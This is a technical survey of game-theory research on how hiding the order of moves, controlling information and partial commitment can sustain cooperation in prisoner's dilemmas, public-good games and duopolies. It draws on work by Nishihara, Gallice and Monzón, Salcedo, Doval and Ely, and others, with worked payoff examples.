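| **Cooperate** | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Full cooperation yields 4, while defecting yields 0, 5 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 5. But suppose players learn how many people have defected so far, and everyone tolerates one defection but not two. The first player then defects and gets 10. Each of the others learns of one defection but doesn't know whether she is second or third. Cooperating yields 3. Defecting yields 0 if she is second, because the third player then defects too, and 5 if she is third, for an average of 2.5. Both therefore cooperate, although the arrangement is unfair to them. Nishihara (2008), in *The Expected Number of Cooperators in the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, finds that for a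 range of payoffs, this partial cooperation is the most any equilibrium can achieve.

Players' places in the order of moves can sometimes be hidden without a planner. In some Japanese villages, people may collect fallen branches for firewood but may not cut living ones. Each household goes to the woods when its supply runs low, so nobody knows the order. The next visitor can see a cut tree but can't tell whether someone has picked up fallen branches. Similarly, on a pasture full of cattle, people don't notice one more calf, but they do notice a goat, which eats grass down to the root and can ruin the land.

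### How stable the cooperation is

In Nishihara's game, everyone defecting whatever they hear is also an equilibrium. An overgrazed pasture could therefore reflect this bad equilibrium, with herders putting goats on it because they expect others to do so anyway. Nishihara (2012), in *On the Resolution of Social Dilemmas Based on the Observation of Non-cooperative Actions*, suggests that such a situation would be easier to fix than one where defecting is best whatever the others do, since changing expectations might be enough.

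Nishihara (1999), in *Stability of the cooperative equilibrium in N-person prisoners' dilemma with sequential moves*, shows that the cooperative equilibrium survives small mistakes if the payoff condition holds by some margin. The equilibrium is also coalition-proof, which roughly means that no group of players can gain from a joint deviation that its own members would stick to.

Cooperation does less well in a large population whose members meet at random, adjust their behaviour gradually and are occasionally replaced by newcomers. While nobody defects, people who would punish a defection behave just like people who would cooperate regardless, so the second kind can become more common. Once few punishers are left and a defector turns up, everyone does best by defecting. Nishihara finds that universal defection is the only stable state in this model if everyone has the same payoffs. If a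 few people have payoffs that lead them to defect all the time, cooperation among the rest can be stable under certain conditions, because regular defections lower the payoff from cooperating unconditionally.

Nishihara also describes an equilibrium for two players who choose their own timing. For particular payoffs, each picks a random moment within a fixed period and cooperates then unless the other has already defected. Their random timing hides the order of moves, so neither a planner nor chance has to set it. It was still an open question in 2012 whether this extends to more players or to general payoffs.

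### Seeing only the last few moves

Nishihara's players learn of any earlier defection, however long ago it happened. Gallice and Monzón (2019) drop this assumption in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*. In their model, nobody decides what to reveal, and each player sees how many of the last m players contributed to a public good.

There are n players in a random order, and each contributes either 1 or nothing. The total is multiplied by r and shared equally, so a contribution returns only r/n to the person who makes it. Since r is between 1 and n, everyone gains if all contribute, but each would rather keep their own money. The first player sees no earlier choices, and anyone with fewer than m predecessors sees all of them. Suppose everyone contributes unless they see a defection. A player who sees m contributions can then reason as follows:

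1. If she contributes, everyone after her will too. All n players contribute, and her payoff is r − 1.
2. If she defects in place t, the t − 1 players before her have contributed and nobody after her will. Her payoff is (r/n)(t − 1).
3. She has m predecessors, so she is equally likely to be in any place from m + 1 to n. On average she is in place (n + m + 1)/2, with (n + m − 1)/2 people before her.
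4. She therefore contributes if r − 1 ≥ (r/n)(n + m − 1)/2.

Multiplying by 2n and collecting the terms in r gives r(n − m + 1) ≥ 2n, which Gallice and Monzón write as

r ≥ 2(1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)).

Players with fewer than m predecessors know their place, but because they move early, they have even more to lose by defecting. The condition therefore covers them too.

Suppose n is 10 and r is 2.5. Contributing then yields 1.5 in any place, while defecting yields nothing in first place, 0.25 in second place and 2.25 in tenth. If players knew their places, those from eighth onwards would rather defect, and cooperation would unravel. If they don't, the result depends on how many earlier choices they see:

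| Earlier choices each player sees (m) | Average payoff from defecting when r = 2.5 | Lowest r for full contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.625 | 2.86 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 10 |

With r at 2.5, full contribution is an equilibrium if players see up to three earlier choices, but not if they see four. Seeing more makes cooperation harder because a player who sees four contributions knows that she isn't among the first four, and so has fewer people left to influence. If players see nine, the last one knows that she is last, and full contribution requires r to be at least 10. But players do have to see at least one earlier choice, because if m were 0, nobody could respond to anybody, and the game would be equivalent to one in which everyone chooses at the same time.

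Nishihara's arrangement would work in this game with r as low as 20/11, or about 1.82, while Gallice and Monzón's model needs an r of 2 when m is 1. The thresholds differ because in Gallice and Monzón's model the first player sees that nobody has moved before her, and everyone else can tell that they aren't first. This makes the later players slightly more pessimistic about how many people they can still influence.

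### What happens after a defection

Players must be willing to carry out the threat to defect after seeing a defection. This condition is easily met in Nishihara's game, because everyone who moves later learns of the defection and nobody can hide it. When players see only the last few choices, later players eventually can't see the defection, so a player might hope to restore cooperation by contributing.

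If m is at least 2, that hope is misplaced. Suppose m is 2 and a player sees one contribution and one defection, without knowing which came first. If the defection came second, the next player will see it too and defect, whatever this one does. If it came first, the next player won't see it, and her contribution could restore cooperation. But that order requires two departures from the plan, a defection and then a contribution by someone who had seen a defection, while the other order requires only one. Gallice and Monzón use sequential equilibrium, which requires beliefs that make sense even after mistakes. In their construction mistakes are vanishingly rare, so she assigns no probability to the order that requires two. She concludes that she can't stop the defections, and defects too.

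If m is 1, a player who sees a defection can stop further defections by contributing, because the next player will see only her contribution and will contribute, as will everyone after that. If nobody else would ever forgive a defection, she expects her contribution to add (n + 1)/3 contributions in total, counting her own, which is 3.67 with ten players. If r is 2.5, she gets back 0.92 for the 1 she pays, so she defects as planned. If r is 3, she gets back 1.1 and would rather contribute. But if everyone forgave defections, defecting would have no consequences and nobody would contribute in the first place.

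Players can sustain full contribution by sometimes forgiving a defection. The more likely later players are to forgive, the less a player gains by forgiving now, since someone else may restore cooperation anyway. Gallice and Monzón show that at some probability of forgiving, a player is indifferent between forgiving and not forgiving, and that full contribution is then an equilibrium. Players don't need to forgive when r is between 2 and 3 − 3/(n + 1), which is 2.73 for ten players. By Gallice and Monzón's formula, they must forgive about 7 percent of the time when r is 3, and about 41 percent of the time when r is 5.

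### Below the threshold

Gallice and Monzón prove that if r is even slightly below the threshold for full contribution, nobody contributes in any equilibrium.

With ten players who each see the last four choices, and r again at 2.5, a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.25 to every player. A player therefore does better to keep her money unless she expects at least three others to contribute after her. Only six players move after seeing four choices. If all six contributed, the first would have five contributors after her, the next four, and so on down to none for the last, which is 2.5 on average. If fewer contributed, the average would be lower still. They can't all expect at least three, so none of the six contributes. The fourth player then has nobody to influence, and the same is true of the three before her.

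Charities can use this sharp cut-off. If m is 1 and a charity's project has an r of 1.6, donors who think as the model assumes will give nothing. If the charity finds a sponsor to add 25 percent to every donation, r rises to 2, just enough for everyone to give. Gallice and Monzón suggest partial matching of this kind.

### Hints about position

People often have some idea of whether they are early or late. Gallice and Monzón model this by giving each player a hint that names her true place with probability λ, and otherwise names one of the other places at random. The hardest player to persuade is one whose hint says that she is last. For m of at least 2, she still contributes if

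r ≥ 2n / [2 + (n − 1 − m)(n − m) / ((n − 1)/(1 − λ) − m)].

With ten players who see two earlier choices, a hint that is right 10 percent of the time is no better than a guess, so the lowest r at which everyone keeps contributing after every hint is still 2.22. It rises to 3.64 if hints are right half the time, and to 7.59 if they are right 90 percent of the time. Unless hints are perfect, some r below 10 is high enough. But in a project with an r of 2.5, everyone keeps contributing only if hints are right no more than about a fifth of the time.

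Players may be able to infer their place from how long they have waited. *Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?* (Riyanto, Roy and Wong, 2025) dealt with this problem by asking all participants in an experiment to decide in advance what to do after each thing they might see. (Participants also kept contributing when they knew their places, contrary to the theory's prediction.) A fundraiser who calls donors one by one over several weeks has the same problem, since a donor called on the last day of a campaign can guess that they are near the end of the order.

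### The prisoner's dilemma without a planner

Gallice and Monzón apply the same reasoning to a group in which each person plays a prisoner's dilemma with every other member and makes one choice that applies to all of them. They scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0, and they use g for the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator. In this report's running example, dividing the payoffs by 5 gives a g of 0.6 when T is 8 and 1.4 when T is 12.

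If everyone cooperates, each player gets n − 1. A player who defects after seeing m cooperators gets 1 + g from each person who moved before her and nothing from those who move later, so she expects (1 + g)(n + m − 1)/2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, for m of at least 2, if

g ≤ 1 − 2m/(n + m − 1).

With ten players who each see two earlier choices, the limit on the right-hand side is 7/11, about 0.64. Cooperation holds when T is 8, but it would fail if each player saw three earlier choices, because the limit would drop to 0.5. When T is 12, cooperation fails for any n and m, since the limit is always below 1. The limit approaches 1 as the group grows, which corresponds to Nishihara's T = 10. A planner who reports every defection can therefore get two players to cooperate when T is 8, but players who see only the last two choices need a group of at least nine. *Position Uncertainty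 in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* tests this version in the laboratory.

 That experiment (2025) keeps the theory's main features, with random places and a view of only the most recent choices.

### Groups that move together

Donors, committees and countries often act in groups, where each member can free-ride on the rest of their own group as well as on other groups. *Efficient public good provision between and within groups* (Anwar, Bruno and colleagues, 2025) extends Gallice and Monzón's model to this case. Groups of equal size move one after another without knowing their place, and the members of a group choose at the same time. Everyone sees the total contributions of the m groups just before theirs.

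With n people in groups of size s, a member who defects still benefits from the s − 1 others in her group, who are choosing at the same moment and can't respond. This raises the threshold to

r ≥ 2n / (n − s(m + 1) + 2),

which is Gallice and Monzón's condition when s is 1. Suppose ten people see only the previous group's total. As individuals they need an r of 2, and in five pairs they need 2.5. In two groups of five they would need 10, which the model rules out, so there must be more than two groups. In a larger population, grouping costs little. A hundred people in ten groups of ten need an r of only 2.44.

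Members of a group don't have to enforce contributions among themselves, because if one defects, the next group sees that the total is short, and neither it nor any later group contributes. So a member who expects the others in her group to contribute also expects her own choice to decide whether later groups do.

Groups also remove the problem that arose when individuals saw only one earlier choice. A single person could restore cooperation by contributing after a defection, but a member of a group can't, because her colleagues have seen the same defection and will defect. The threat to defect is therefore credible without any forgiveness, however high r is. Anwar and colleagues find that when r is high enough, there are also at least two equilibria in which people sometimes forgive. In these equilibria, each member of a larger group must be more forgiving, because cooperation resumes only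 if the whole group forgives at once.

They suggest that a fundraiser could divide potential donors into groups, approach the groups in turn, and tell each one whether the previous group met its target, without letting any group know that it is the last. They also argue that the lack of one grand coalition of countries might help climate agreements, since several groups acting in turn could each have a reason to contribute. The fundraising proposal is more convincing, because a charity can keep its list of donors private, while governments announce their climate pledges publicly and a bloc of countries can easily count how many others have yet to act.

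## Changing information and the order of moves together

If a designer hides the order of moves and reports only defections, two prisoners can cooperate as long as T, the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, is at most 10. This is only one way to combine an order of moves with an information structure. If T is 12, the designer would want to know whether another combination works. An analyst who sees two strangers cooperate would want to know whether any combination can explain it. Salcedo answers both questions by describing every outcome that these combinations can produce.

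### A mediator who sets the order

In the basic version, two players each take one action, and a mediator manages them as follows:

1. She draws a combination of actions, one for each player, and decides who will move first. The odds of going first can depend on the combination.
2. She visits the first player, privately recommends an action and watches what the player does.
3. She visits the other player. If the first player obeyed, she recommends the action she originally drew. If not, she recommends the action that hurts the first player most.

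The players hear nothing except their own recommendation. Let ν(a) be the probability that the mediator draws the combination a, and let pᵢ(a) be the chance that player i then moves first. A player i who hears "take aᵢ" and considers taking bᵢ instead will obey if

Σ ν(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ(a)) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(a) wᵢ(bᵢ)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the actions a₋ᵢ that the mediator may have drawn for the other player. The first term in the brackets is the payoff from obeying. The second covers the case where player i moves second. The other player has already taken a₋ᵢ and can't respond, so player i gets the payoff from bᵢ against it. The third covers the case where player i moves first and the mediator can have the other player punish i. The term wᵢ(bᵢ) is the lowest payoff player i can get from bᵢ, given the available punishments. The distribution ν is an interdependent-choice equilibrium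 if the mediator can set the odds of moving first so that this constraint holds for both players, every recommendation and every alternative.

Salcedo proves that no other order of moves or information structure can produce anything more, as long as the players can't make commitments, pay each other or meet again. This is because a player about to act in any such game faces one of two cases. If the other player's action is already settled, a deviation can't change it. If it isn't settled, the worst that can follow is the harshest response. These cases correspond to the last two terms of the constraint. The mediator also tells the players only what they need to know, which leaves them fewer chances to deviate profitably than in the original game.

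If the mediator can use any action as a punishment, the designer can find her best outcome with a linear programme, as she could when everyone moved at the same time. The unknowns are now the probabilities of each combination of actions and first mover.

### Why there is no folk theorem

If pᵢ were 0 for both players, nobody could respond to a deviation, and the constraint would be the one for a correlated equilibrium. Adding a threat can only make deviating less attractive, so every correlated equilibrium is also an interdependent-choice equilibrium. If pᵢ were 1 for both players, every deviator would face the harshest response, and an outcome would only have to be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least the payoff they could secure against that response. Every interdependent-choice equilibrium is individually rational, but many individually rational outcomes are not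 interdependent-choice equilibria, because the two players can't both move first.

Repeated games don't have this limit. The folk theorems for these games show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any individually rational outcome, because both players can expect punishment in later rounds. Salcedo points out that the two kinds of game have similar constraints, with the weight that players place on the future taking the place of pᵢ. For the prisoners to cooperate every time, each must satisfy 5 ≥ (1 − pᵢ)T, so pᵢ must be at least 1 − 5/T:

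| T | Lowest pᵢ at which a player cooperates | Both players' requirements added up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 12 | 7/12 | 7/6 |

Two prisoners who play repeatedly can both put a weight of 7/12 on the future, but two who play once can't both have a 7/12 chance of going first, because their chances can't add up to more than 1.

Salcedo uses a game between two business partners, adapted from one of Aumann's, to show that the mediator can also improve on correlated equilibrium. Each partner works or shirks, and each prefers to shirk if the other works. Suppose the payoffs are these:

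| | Other works | Other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 6 | 2 |
| **Shirk** | 7 | 0 |

With signals alone, the partners can average at most 5.25 each, because they can't both work all the time. A mediator who also controls the order of moves can have both work every time, which gives them 6 each. A partner who shirks gets 7 if the other has already worked and 0 if the other can still respond. These cases are equally likely, so shirking averages 3.5, less than the 6 from working.

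### The limit at T = 10

The table showed that the prisoners can't always cooperate when T is above 10. In that case, the constraint also prevents them from cooperating even some of the time, and prevents one from cooperating while the other defects.

Let c be the probability that the mediator tells both prisoners to cooperate, and let p be the chance that player 1 then goes first. Let e₁ be the probability that she tells only player 1 to cooperate, and e₂ the probability that she tells only player 2 to. A prisoner who defects gets 0 if the other defects too, so defecting yields something only against a partner who has already cooperated. The constraints for obeying "cooperate" are

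5c − 10e₁ ≥ (1 − p)Tc for player 1, and

5c − 10e₂ ≥ pTc for player 2.

Adding them makes p disappear:

(10 − T)c ≥ 10(e₁ + e₂).

If T is above 10, the left side is negative unless c is 0, while the right side can't be negative. So c, e₁ and e₂ must all be 0, and neither prisoner ever cooperates. When T is exactly 10, both can cooperate every time, so a tiny increase in T can lower the highest possible rate of cooperation from 100 percent to zero.

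An analyst who sees two people cooperate when T is 12 can also use this result to rule out explanations based on who moved first or what each player knew. Either the players could make some kind of commitment, or they expected to meet again, or the analyst has the payoffs wrong.

Below the limit, the designer can favour one side to some extent. When T is 8, e₁ + e₂ can be as large as a fifth of c. Suppose the mediator tells both prisoners to cooperate five times out of six, and otherwise tells player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate. When both are told to cooperate, player 1 goes first 3/8 of the time. Player 1 then gets 5.5 on average and player 2 gets 2.5, which is exactly what player 2 would get by always defecting. Compared with both always cooperating, player 1 gains half a point and player 2 loses two and a half.

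### Punishments that players are willing to carry out

In writing the constraint, we have so far assumed that the second player will carry out the punishment. This is safe in the prisoner's dilemma, because the punishment is to defect, which a prisoner would rather do anyway. The assumption doesn't hold for the partners, because a partner who knows that the other has shirked would get 2 by working and only 0 by shirking in return, and so wouldn't punish.

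The mediator can get around this by making the punishment look like an ordinary instruction. Suppose that 98 percent of the time she tells both partners to work, 1 percent of the time she tells only the first to shirk, and 1 percent of the time only the second. As long as nobody disobeys, a partner who hears "shirk" knows that the other is working, and gladly obeys. If one partner disobeys by shirking, the mediator sends the other the same "shirk" message, and that partner cannot tell that this time it is a punishment. The partners get 5.97 each on average, and the mediator can bring this arbitrarily close to 6 by reducing how often she tells only one partner to shirk.

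Salcedo shows that something similar works in most games. The standard is sequential equilibrium, which requires every player's choice to be optimal even after a deviation, given beliefs that small mistakes could explain. Every interdependent-choice equilibrium meets this standard if no player has a strictly dominated action (one that some other action or mixture of actions always beats). With two players, as with the partners, the mediator may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the outcome she wants.

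The reason is that theory says little about what players should believe after something they didn't expect. A player will carry out any punishment that would be a best response to some deviation, if she believes that this deviation is the one that occurred. Salcedo's example is a prisoner's dilemma with two extra actions for each player:

| | Left | Cooperate | Defect | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
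| **Top** | 3, 0 | 0, k | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Cooperate** | k, 0 | 6, 6 | 2, 9 | k, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 0, k | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Defecting is too weak a punishment here, because a prisoner who defects gets 9 or 5, an average of 7, while one who cooperates gets 6. If player 2 punishes with Left instead, the average falls to 4.5. When k is 2, Left is player 2's best response to Bottom, so she will play it if she believes player 1 chose Bottom. Similarly, player 1 can punish with Top, believing player 2 chose Left. Cooperation is then a sequential equilibrium, although it depends on each player misjudging what the other was tempted to do.

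When k is 5, player 1 does better by cooperating than by choosing Top or Bottom, whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does better by cooperating than by choosing Left or Right, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 would now choose Top only if he thought he was moving first and player 2 would reward him with Left. But player 2 would choose Left only if she thought she was moving first. The punishments would work only if the players disagreed about the order of moves. Sequential equilibrium doesn't allow that, so mutual defection is the only outcome left.

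For games with dominated actions, Salcedo gives a procedure that starts by allowing every action as a punishment. It then removes each action that no interdependent-choice equilibrium uses when the only punishments allowed are the remaining actions and best responses to some belief, and repeats this until nothing changes. The outcomes that survive are all achievable with credible punishments, but the procedure can miss other achievable outcomes, and Salcedo did not find a practical test that identifies them all. For games with two players and two actions each, there is an exact test that covers almost all payoffs. A punishment is usable unless the punisher's best possible payoff from it is below their worst possible payoff from the other action. The comparison is repeated after removing any action that fails.

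### The duopoly with a mediator

The duopoly firms earn most in total if one produces 5/6 and the other produces nothing, because each further unit costs less than the last. They then earn 0.417 together, or 0.208 each on average if a coin toss decides who produces. But the idle firm would rather produce 0.139 and earn 0.012.

A mediator can solve this with the method she used for the partners. 99 times out of 100, she first tells the idle firm to produce nothing, then tells the other to produce 5/6. The remaining time, she first tells the producing firm to produce 1, then tells the idle firm to produce nothing. If the firm she instructs first disobeys, she tells the other to produce 1.

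A firm can't make a profit against a rival that produces 1, so the idle firm obeys. A firm told to produce 1 believes that it is moving first and that its rival will stay out if it obeys. Obeying therefore earns it 0.4. If it disobeyed, the mediator would tell the rival to produce 1 and the firm would make no profit, so it obeys. An output of 5/6 is the best response to a rival that has produced nothing. Salcedo's theorems require the firms to choose from a finite list of outputs, and the same plan works if that list includes the outputs used here.

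The secrecy is essential. If the second firm could see what the first had done, the firm told to stay idle could produce 1, keep its rival out and earn 0.4 itself. The table compares the most the firms can earn with the results from the earlier sections:

| What the designer changes | Outputs | Average profit per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals before a simultaneous choice | 5/11 and 5/11 | 0.124 | 3.09 |
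| Order only, with a random leader whose output the other sees | 1 and 0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Both | almost always 5/6 and 0 | 0.208 | 3.17 |

Customers pay the lowest price when the designer changes only the order of moves and the highest when she changes both the order and the information. A competition authority should therefore worry more about an intermediary who controls both what the firms see and which firm goes first than about one who controls only the order.

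### Adding an uncertain state

In Salcedo's model, players know all the payoffs. Doval and Ely let payoffs depend on an uncertain state, and characterise every outcome that can arise under some extensive form and some information structure. They call these outcomes coordinated equilibria, a name they chose independently of Salcedo, who had used it in a 2012 draft.

Their result lets a designer work with a single standard game, the canonical extensive form, instead of searching through every possible game. Chance first draws the state. On their turn, each player receives a private recommendation but is free to take any action. Later recommendations can depend on what earlier players did. The obedience constraint now averages over the states as well as the other players' actions.

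For example, suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma T is 8 with probability 1/3 and 12 with probability 2/3, and only the mediator knows which. Adding up the two prisoners' constraints as before shows that they can't cooperate more often when T is 12 than when it is 8. The mediator can therefore recommend cooperation every time T is 8 and half the time when it is 12. A prisoner who hears "cooperate" then thinks the two values are equally likely, so T is 10 on average, which is just low enough for the prisoner to cooperate.

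| What the designer does | How often both cooperate |
|---|---|
| Sends signals about T, with simultaneous moves | Never |
| Hides the order, reports defections and says nothing about T | Never |
| Hides the order, reports defections and reveals T | 1/3 of the time |
| Hides the order and makes recommendations that depend on T | 2/3 of the time |

Signals about T were useless when the prisoners moved at the same time, because defecting was better whatever the value of T. Once the order of moves gives them a reason to cooperate, the designer can use the cases where the temptation is small to support cooperation in the cases where it is large. The investment rate of 0.775 for the government and a single firm came from the same calculation.

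Doval and Ely also show how to adapt their concept to perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires players to behave sensibly after a deviation. Players must want to obey at every point they might reach, and must follow Bayes' rule where possible, even after a surprise has forced them to form new beliefs. The supplement to the paper proves that any perfect Bayesian equilibrium outcome they consider can also arise in a game where players don't randomise and chance moves only once, at the start. A designer could therefore make all her random draws before the first player acts.

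### Three ways to let commitment in

The characterisation covers only extensive forms that Doval and Ely call admissible, in which players must make their own choice, know which action they are taking, and have every original action available when they choose. The three examples in the supplement show how dropping any one of these conditions gives players some power to commit.

The first example allows delegation in a prisoner's dilemma with the recurring payoffs and a T of 10. Player 1 could either defect or let player 2 choose one action for both of them. Player 2 would choose cooperation, since mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 0, so player 1 would gain by handing over the decision. The size of T doesn't matter, because player 2 can't defect against a cooperator. In effect, player 1 has promised to cooperate if and only if player 2 does, which is a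 simple conditional commitment.

Without delegation, both players can always cooperate when T is 10 only if each is equally likely to go first. With the payoffs in the supplement, a mediator who tosses a fair coin to decide who goes first can therefore just reproduce the outcome. Delegation achieves something new only when T is above 10.

Players can also delegate to a random device. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, discuss an example of this from Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial:

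| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. Suppose each player can choose, before any draw, whether to be bound by a device that picks one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. If both accept, each gets 4 on average. A player who refuses gets at most 8/3, so both accept.

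In this game a mediator who controls the order of moves can get the same 4 without binding anybody. The players are tempted to disobey in only two cells. When the mediator draws Bottom and Right, player 1 would rather switch to Top, so she has player 1 move first. When she draws Centre and Middle, player 2 would rather switch to Left, so she has player 2 move first. If player 1 switches to Top, she tells player 2 to play Middle, and if player 2 switches to Left, she tells player 1 to play Bottom. Either punishment cuts the disobedient player's payoff from 2 to 1. The mediator also recommends both of these actions in normal play, so the players have no reason to refuse. Control over timing can therefore replace delegation when the players are tempted on different occasions, but it fails in the prisoner's dilemma with a high T because both are tempted on the same occasion.

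The second example has three players. Player 2 always does best by choosing one particular action, so only the payoffs to players 1 and 3 matter:

| | Player 3 chooses F | Player 3 chooses G |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 10, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 1 | 0.5, −1 |

Player 1 always prefers A, so player 3 responds with G and player 1 gets 1. The example adds a third option for player 1, which results in A or B by chance without telling player 1 which. If the two are equally likely, player 3 is indifferent and may choose F half the time, which gives player 1 an average of 2.875. No mediator could achieve this by recommending A or B, because player 1, if told to take B, would get at most 0.5 by obeying and at least 1 by switching to A. Not knowing the result commits player 1 to a coin toss that player 1 wouldn't otherwise follow.

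In the third example, which Doval and Ely base on one of Roger Myerson's, player 1 has a safe action, T, that gives both players 2. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 1 takes T | Player 1 takes M | Player 1 takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 takes L** | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 2 takes R** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Suppose player 1 can start by permanently giving up T. A coin toss then decides who moves next, and the other player sees that move before replying. If player 1 moves next, player 1 plays M and player 2 replies with L. If player 2 moves next, player 2 plays R and player 1's best remaining reply is B. Each gets 3 on average, so giving up T is worthwhile. But if T were still available, player 1 would answer R with T and get 2 instead of 1. Player 1 therefore never plays B in an admissible game, and player 2 can never get more than 2 in such a game.

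All three devices help because a player gives something up before the moment of choice. The exclusions matter in practice because people often appoint agents, sign contracts that leave details for later and let algorithms choose for them. An analyst who applies coordinated equilibrium to such a setting may wrongly rule out what people do.

### Who can control the timing

Few designers have all the powers of the mediator in these models. A lawyer can schedule clients' meetings, and a fundraiser can decide whom to call first, but a bank supervisor can't set the order in which investors withdraw their money. She can still choose what a stress test reveals. Inostroza and Pavan (2025) discuss stress tests and similar interventions, which release information to influence what people do.

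Salcedo considers an intermediate case, in which the mediator controls when she gives her recommendations but not when the players act. A player who plans to disobey can then wait until she has left, so she has to use the same punishment for every deviation, and the deviator can choose the best reply to it. When each player has only two actions, this restriction makes no difference, because there is only one way to disobey. The limit of 10 in the prisoner's dilemma therefore applies to this mediator too. The duopoly plan also still works, since she already responds to every deviation by telling the rival to produce 1.

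Where rules or habit fix the order, Makris and Renou's theory is the right one to use, and the loss from not controlling the order can be large. In their two-stage example, a designer can get player 1 an average payoff of 2.5 if player 1 moves first, but only 1 if player 2 does. Their approach, unlike Doval and Ely's, also covers states that the players' own actions change. Makris and Renou mention firms that invest in becoming compatible before a merger, and firms that manage inventories.

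Some of the mediator's powers are less realistic than they look. Salcedo's players act instantly and can't use the passing of time to work out their place in the order. The mediator sees every action perfectly and at no cost. Salcedo grants that this is less plausible in larger groups. The mediator must also stick to her plan, even though the models don't let the players commit to theirs. In the lawyer story, a lawyer who preferred one client could quietly tell him that the other had already kept silent, and cooperation would collapse.

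Designers sometimes use the order of moves for simpler purposes than punishment. Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz, in *Persuasion with Multiple Actions*, study a sender who wants to influence several people, each of whom takes one action. The sender can give everyone a single public signal and have them act together, or inform them and have them act one at a time. They work out when having people act one at a time is better for the sender, and which order is best. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) instead uses sequential recommendations to build cooperation gradually among cautious players who doubt that others will follow their instructions.

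*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) studies which patterns of choice over time an analyst could explain by some flow of information. In one example, a manager wants an employee to work hard in both stages of a project that may be easy or difficult. To find the largest share of employees who could work hard in both stages, the paper gives an information structure that achieves this share and a plan for deviating that rules out any larger one.

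All these theories assume that the order of moves matters only through what players can see or respond to. If player 2 learns nothing about player 1's earlier choice, the game should play out as if both had chosen at the same time. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) questions this. In its model, player 1 wrongly plans as if player 2 could see the hidden move and respond to it. In a prisoner's dilemma with a hidden first move, Nash equilibrium predicts that timing makes no difference, but in this model it can. If people reason this way, a designer could change their behaviour just by having one of them move first, without showing the other that move.

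## Limiting what a leader can commit to

A Stackelberg leader fixes one exact output before its rival moves. Few real commitments are that precise. A firm that builds a factory caps its output but can still produce less, and a drug company that invests while its patent lasts narrows its later choices without fixing them. Bizzotto and colleagues study leaders that can commit only partially in this way.

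A commitment structure is a collection of sets of actions that together include every action the leader has. In the first stage of the game, the leader publicly picks one of these sets. In the second stage, the leader and follower choose their actions at the same time, and the leader must choose from the set it picked. If the structure is a single set containing every action, the pick doesn't restrict the leader, and the game has the Cournot outcome. If each action is in a set by itself, picking a set commits the leader to one action, and the game has the Stackelberg outcome.

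An outcome is plausible if it is a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome under some commitment structure. For each set of actions the leader could pick, the players share an expectation of which action the leader would then take, and the follower makes its best reply to that action. This expectation can be part of an equilibrium only if no other action in the set would give the leader a higher payoff against that reply. The leader picks the set from which it expects the highest payoff. Sets the leader doesn't pick also affect the outcome, because expecting a low payoff from one of them can keep the leader from picking it.

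### Splitting the duopoly's outputs in two

Suppose the leader in the recurring duopoly can commit only to producing less than 3/2 or to producing at least 3/2. If it picks the lower interval, both firms produce the Cournot output of 5/11 and earn 0.124. If it picks the upper interval, the follower stays out. The leader would then prefer to produce 5/6, but it has committed to at least 3/2. It sells 3/2 at a price of 2.5 and earns 0.15, so it picks the upper interval.

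The leader produces 50% more than a Stackelberg leader and earns well under half as much, but still more than at the Cournot outcome. If the dividing line is moved so that the upper interval starts at x, the leader produces x as long as this earns it at least the Cournot profit, which is true for any x from 5/11 to about 1.53.

No other way of dividing the outputs into intervals adds to this range. Every division has an interval that contains 5/11. If the players expected the leader to produce less than 5/11 after picking that interval, the leader would want to produce a little more, and the interval would allow it. If they expected more than 5/11, the leader would want to produce a little less, which the interval would also allow. The only equilibrium output in that interval is therefore 5/11, so the leader can secure the Cournot profit by picking it.

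### Several Cournot outcomes

This argument works only if there is a single Cournot outcome. If the cost of x units is 3x − 0.6x², so that unit costs fall faster as output grows, the same market has three Cournot outcomes. The leader produces 0, 5/9 or 5/4 and earns 0, 0.123 or 0.625 respectively. In the first and last of these, only one firm produces.

Let U(x) be the leader's profit from x when the follower makes its best reply, and let φ(x) be the leader's own best response to that reply. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that a division into intervals can lead to x if and only if some Cournot output c satisfies

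U(c) ≤ U(x) and (φ(x) − x)(c − x) ≥ 0.

The second condition means that the leader would like to move from x toward c. For example, a leader expected to produce 0.8 would rather produce φ(0.8), about 0.94. It stays at 0.8 only if 0.8 is the top of its interval. The output 5/4 then belongs to an interval that starts above 0.8, where the players can only settle on 5/4. The leader would earn 0.625 there and only 0.344 at 0.8, so it does not stay at 0.8. The same reasoning rules out every output between 5/9 and 5/4. The leader can end up producing 5/9, even though it prefers all of these outputs to 5/9.

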